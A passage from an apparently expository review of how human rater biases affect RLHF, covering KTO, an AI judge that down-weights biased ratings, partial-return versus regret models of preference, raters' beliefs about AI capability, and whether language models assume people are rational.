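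More fundamentally, KTO does not model how raters reach their verdicts. It treats every thumbs-up as proof that an answer is good. Its gains and losses are changes in the probability of an answer, which the rater cannot see. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

The S-shaped curve may help for a reason unrelated to psychology. Each example affects training in proportion to σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 at the reference point but only 0.007 when κ(r − z₀) is 5 or −5. An answer labelled good therefore has little effect on training if the model gives it a very low probability. Some of these answers are mislabelled, so reducing their effect reduces noise, but it can also exclude difficult examples that are necessary for training.

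Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that when raters disagree about two answers, a KTO update with equal λs moves the model towards the majority's choice. DPO can end up favouring the minority's choice if the reference model strongly favoured it. KTO's behaviour is an advantage when raters' errors are scattered, but it would not help with an error that most raters share.

Other researchers have adapted the loss to tasks far from its original use. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) applies it to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) applies it to the factual accuracy of reasoning models. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2026), Gong, Varakantham and Kumar use a similar loss to teach simulated robots from labels of safe and unsafe behaviour. Weighting the two kinds of label separately is useful there because one may be much rarer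 than the other.

### Trusting some ratings less than others

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the Boltzmann rule but give each rating its own β. An AI judge reads the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rating's β is then

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

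where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the larger of their two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A rating with D = 0.2 therefore had a β of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 had a β of 0.002, so training almost ignored it.

Suppose four people rate the same pair of answers, and three of them choose the biased one. With β = 1 for everyone, the reward model scores the biased answer log 3 = 1.1 units higher. If the judge gives the sound choice a D of 0.2 and the biased choices 0.6, the sound answer scores about 5.6 units higher. If the judge swaps these D values, the biased answer scores about 7.8 units higher, which is much worse than having no judge.

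The judge assesses both the chosen answer and whether the question is tempting. Someone with statistical training who avoids the conjunction fallacy gives useful evidence, and lowering β for every rating of the Linda problem would discard that evidence. When Horter and colleagues used only the question, the trained model gave the sound answer 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β. Using only the chosen answer raised this to 54.6%.

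The researchers used two existing sets of questions designed to reveal biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, such as neglecting base rates and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases, but the researchers excluded stereotyping. They reduced each question to a sound answer and a biased one.

No people rated these answers. The researchers simulated raters by labelling the biased answer as the preferred one in a fixed share of cases, usually three out of four. They then trained a reward model and used it to train a language model. The share of sound answers on new CogBias questions was:

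| Sound labels to biased labels | Fixed β = 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time. A quarter of the labels were sound, so the drop to 1.8% shows that training can amplify a shared error. Other fixed values of β and random values did no better, as one would expect if β matters only when it varies with the quality of the rating.

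Guessing between two answers would score 50%. The 67.6% is well above that, but on BRU the method scored only 49.2%. This was still much better than the 9 to 10% from training with a fixed β. It was also 8.3 points better than the untrained model, but with 21 test questions that difference was not statistically significant.

The gains depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. Across the types of bias in CogBias, accuracy and the improvement over fixed β had a rank correlation of 0.84. All 21 types on which the judge was more than 85% accurate improved by over 80 percentage points, while the four on which it was less than 55% accurate improved by at most one point. The judge also needed correcting, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which it tended to pick the wrong answer as the biased one, and reversed its verdicts for those types.

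After this correction, the CogBias judge identified the biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. A developer could therefore have had better training labels by replacing the simulated ratings with the judge's verdicts. Horter and colleagues did not test this alternative. Their method would be more valuable if real raters knew things the judge did not, because it would then be worth keeping most of their ratings and discounting a few. Testing this requires real ratings that are mostly sound.

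The researchers worry that their method is paternalistic, because it lets an AI model overrule what people have explicitly said. They reply that they reinterpret ratings only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for the conjunction fallacy, which many people would accept as a mistake once someone explained it, but less so for choices that depend on values. Someone who finishes a dull book they paid for may be committing the sunk cost fallacy, or may simply like finishing things. A judge that flags the choice makes what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. A less paternalistic system could ask raters to reconsider suspect ratings, as the Cornell students reconsidered their investment choices.

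### What the rater is judging

A varying β still assumes that researchers know what raters are trying to judge. This is less clear when they compare stretches of behaviour, such as two short clips of a robot, instead of complete answers. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes two mainstream models. In the partial-return model, raters add up the rewards within each clip. In the regret model, they judge how far each action falls short of the best one available:

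regret = Σ (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)), summing over the steps of the clip,

where V and Q assume perfect play afterwards.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, illustrate the difference between the partial-return and regret models with a delivery game in which each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose one van makes three moves straight towards the goal and is then two moves away, while another makes three moves to fetch a coin and is then six moves away. Their partial returns are −3 and −2, so at β = 1 the partial-return model predicts that 27% of raters will prefer the direct van. With perfect play from then on, the vans would finish with 45 and 42 points, so their regrets are 0 and 3, and the regret model predicts that 95% will prefer the direct van. If a program assumes partial return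 when raters think in terms of regret, it will overestimate how much they value moves towards the goal for their own sake, because raters favour those moves for where they lead.

An earlier study by Knox and others found that the regret model fits people's choices better. But *SP3O* (2026) objects that the model requires raters to know or estimate how good each action is. It proposes a compromise in which raters need to understand only what the AI system they are evaluating would do next.

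Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the regret model to language models that reason step by step. They argue that someone reading half a solution imagines how it will continue and compares it with what the writer could have done instead. For the habit of comparing events with alternatives, they cite a 1986 paper by Kahneman and Dale Miller. Their method, RePO, scores a step as

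κ × (log(π(step)/π_ref(step)) − D),

where π is the best policy and D measures how far the model that wrote the step is likely to stray from that policy afterwards. DPO uses only the logarithm.

RePO generally did better than DPO, but its results against KTO were mixed. On the smaller of two Qwen models, RePO scored 36.6% to KTO's 34.7% on one test of answer quality, but 27.1% to KTO's 30.4% on another. More importantly, the training data cannot show how people judge, because the preference data for general questions were synthetic and the mathematical data labelled correct solutions as better than incorrect ones. RePO may be a good way to train models even if raters do not think in terms of regret.

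For most current RLHF on language models, the choice between partial return and regret matters little. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that a rater usually judges one complete answer, so there are no later steps to consider. The choice matters more for long conversations and for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Raters who think ahead also have to guess how capable the AI system will be. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can drive straight along a cliff edge or take a longer, safer road. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. But if raters prefer it because they overestimate the car, training may teach the car to drive where it is likely to fall.

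The model replaces perfect play in the regret formula with whatever the rater expects the AI to do. Under simplifying assumptions, it can be proved that misjudging the value of one action by δ reduces the trained system's total reward by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, a one-point error could reduce total reward by up to ten points.

They then simulated raters who advised an agent on a grid with cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the raters assumed a rate of random moves that could be wrong. The average rewards for some combinations were:

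| Raters assume | Agent never moves at random | 10% of the time | 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random moves | 7.92 | 3.11 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −10.91 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −7.36 |

Raters with accurate beliefs about the agent did best when it was perfect and when it made the most random moves. But when 10% of its moves were random, raters who wrongly assumed it was perfect did better than those who knew how often it moved randomly, so the theory's prediction holds only roughly.

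Dandekar and colleagues also tested real people. Each participant first saw a video of a self-driving car driving well, a video of one crashing, or no video. They then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster and a more cautious way of driving the same route. The final analysis covered 138 people and used only the answers they were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

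The researchers call this priming, but the video gave participants relevant information, unlike the cues in the failed priming studies. A rational rater would recommend caution for a car that crashes. But the crash might instead have affected raters by making accidents come to mind more easily. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show some participants a crash by an unrelated car. That should have little effect if raters are responding to beliefs about the rated car's abilities, but Kahneman's account suggests that it could still make them more cautious.

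Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of the AI's current behaviour. They warn that selecting unusually good or bad examples would be manipulation.

### Training the rater to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's ratings fit the learning program's assumptions, rather than the reverse. They taught participants the rewards of the delivery game, so that everyone had the same goal, and then varied how they collected the ratings.

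In one experiment with 124 people, some saw each clip's partial return or regret. Their choices moved towards whichever quantity they saw. Showing people these quantities is useful only as a demonstration, because a developer who knew the true rewards would not need raters. In another experiment, with ten people per group, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, and their choices again moved towards it.

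The training transferred less well to a new game with different rewards. People who had learned to calculate partial return still rated more in line with it, but training in regret made no significant difference. Those trained in regret also reported more trouble concentrating. The researchers suspect that the calculation exhausted them, and suggest teaching people to judge regret intuitively, using System 1, instead of calculating it with System 2. Kahneman's view of skill suggests that practice could make this work. Participants without special training already rated more in line with regret than with partial return.

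The simplest intervention was to change the question. Groups of nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved ratings towards partial return, while asking about decision-making had no significant effect on how closely ratings followed regret. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to move people towards a third model significantly moved them towards regret instead.

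These effects differ from framing in the disease problem, where the options were identical. A path can have better immediate outcomes and still reflect worse decision-making, so people may reasonably give different answers. This is a problem for RLHF because the question "Which do you prefer?" leaves raters to decide what to judge. The results are also less certain than the p-values suggest, because the tests compared individual ratings and each person gave dozens of them.

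Training raters makes their choices easier for a program to interpret, but it could also hide the preferences they would otherwise have expressed. This would be a risk if a company trained people to rate political or medical answers by a formula. The risk did not arise in the delivery game because the researchers had assigned the goal.

Time pressure might also change ratings. Horter and colleagues mention it as a cause of bias, but their simulated raters had no time limit. A company could test this by randomly varying how long raters have for each pair of answers. If Kahneman is right, tempting first impressions should mislead rushed raters more often.

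### Whether language models expect people to be rational

AI models now do some of the rating. Ethayarajh and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge in many of their experiments, and it agreed with individual human judgments only 66 to 69% of the time. An AI judge that assumes people choose rationally may also mistake their errors for preferences.

Some evidence suggests that language models do make this assumption. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, which tested models that are now well out of date and found that they treat people as highly rational decision-makers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise, and show only weak loss aversion. This finding concerns the models' own choices, however, and a model that chooses rationally might still predict that people will not.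 Centaur's success in predicting people's choices suggests that language models can learn to do this.

A model can also fail people by writing for an ideally rational reader. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) compares simulated rational decision-makers with simulated "behavioural" ones. Given text from the smallest instruction-trained Llama model tested, the rational ones were right 79.3% of the time and the behavioural ones 72.4%. When models differed only in how they worded the same information, the smaller models still had larger gaps and the larger models had no significant gap. Simulated readers are a weak substitute for people, but the comparison suggests a reason to rate an explanation by what readers decide after reading it, as well as by whether they like it.

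A direct way to test a model's assumptions about raters would be to have it predict how many of them will choose a biased answer. The questions would have to be new, because any current model's training data will include the Linda problem. If a model predicted that one rater in ten would commit a fallacy that nine in ten commit, it would be bad at judging which ratings to trust.
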